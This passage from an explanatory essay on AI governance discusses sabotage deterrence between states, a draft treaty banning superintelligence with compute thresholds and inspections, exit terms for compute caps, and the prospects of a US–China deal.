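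Critics doubt that states could meet that condition. The attacker has to know about the project in time and agree with its rival on roughly where the limit lies. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but progress in AI is gradual, and a sudden improvement in algorithms may leave no outward sign. Sabotage may also achieve little if the developer keeps copies of its model in several places. The threat of sabotage would encourage governments to bury and scatter their data centres, which would also make them harder for inspectors to find.

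The threat could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. A government whose data centres failed by accident might blame a rival, since it is often hard to establish who carried out a cyberattack. A state might also strike too early, a concern that Root's finding about pre-emptive strikes supports.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that keeps disruption as a last resort, after sanctions and other pressure. Disruption would be less dangerous under such an agreement than without one. If the parties have already defined what they forbid, a state is less likely to attack a project that its rival considers legitimate, and inspectors can settle some suspicions before anyone acts on them.

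### A draft ban on superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that building superintelligence with present methods would probably lead to human extinction. Their draft agreement therefore aims to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would form an executive council and could later admit other powerful states. A technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections.

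The rules depend on the size of a training run:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The draft would require any computing power greater than that of 16 H100 chips to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions used above, they would take about five years to reach the prohibited level, so an owner who obeyed this rule could hardly break the training limit by accident. Enforcing the rule would mean registering equipment that a small company or a university department could afford. Satellites are not useful for finding equipment on such a small scale, so the draft relies on supply records, national police, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

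The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. This restriction covers progress in algorithms, which limits on chips would miss, but it would be the hardest part of the draft to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage people to report violations. A state that trusted its scientists to keep a secret might still continue the research with a small team.

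Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would forgo benefits from AI, give up America's lead, expose sensitive information and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They thought in 2025 that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that the political will to do so did not exist. They also include a staged version that builds up to the full agreement. Their case for accepting these drawbacks depends on the chance of extinction. A government that puts it at one in ten may find them reasonable, while one that thinks it negligible will conclude that the agreement sacrifices a great deal to stop a useful technology.

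### When the limits should end

Finke considers how an agreement of this kind should end. He imagines that China and NATO members have capped the computing used to train AI, and asks what would let them raise the cap. He looked at earlier weapons and environmental agreements, including the Washington Naval Treaty and the ABM Treaty, and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave early.

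He judges possible terms by whether they track the danger, whether everyone can tell when the parties have met them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have worked before. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to safety, and developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the last months preparing to train much larger models. A council of experts would track the danger better, but states might hesitate to join because the council could weigh unemployment or extinction differently than their governments would.

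Finke recommends a compromise in which the limits would last for a fixed period, and an organisation created at the start would then specify the conditions for safe development. This lets countries sign before anyone knows what evidence of safety should look like. It also postpones a difficult negotiation to a time when each country may know better which conditions would favour it.

Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on how fast an outsider could build a frontier data centre; the quickest so far took around four months. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had shorter notice periods. The Washington treaty required two years' notice, less than the three years it took to build a battleship. Four months would protect the remaining parties only if they kept chips and staff ready to restart,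 which would also make a secret breakout easier.

In his scenario, no state can switch off another's chips, so the parties comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak safeguard if one party believes it can gain a permanent advantage.

### Could the two countries make a deal?

One reason to think a deal is feasible is that the technology is concentrated. Two governments control most of the leading developers, and only a few manufacturers make the chips. Under a cap near today's frontier, inspectors would need to find only very large secret sites, at least for the first year or two. The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons while they were far more hostile to each other than the United States and China are now. Both the American and Chinese governments also say that people should stay in control of AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will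 Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that they should work together to ensure this.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to their first nuclear limits once they were roughly equal and could survive a good deal of cheating. In AI, by contrast, the United States believes it is ahead and wants to stay there, while China suspects that calls for safety are meant to keep it behind. If China accepted a cap now, it would be agreeing to second place, as Japan's navy did in 1922 and came to resent. If the United States let China catch up first, it would give up the lead its officials most want to protect. The two countries could still be arguing over these terms when a cap near the frontier stops being easy to verify.

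The second case is stronger as of December 2026, because Trump has refused to slow down and China has made no offer that would test his refusal. Verification isn't yet the main obstacle, but it would become so if a serious accident or a change of government made both sides want a limit, since registering millions of chips and agreeing on inspection methods would take time. The two governments could begin that work through their new dialogue without promising to slow down, but both would have to decide that it was worth revealing more about their data centres to each other.
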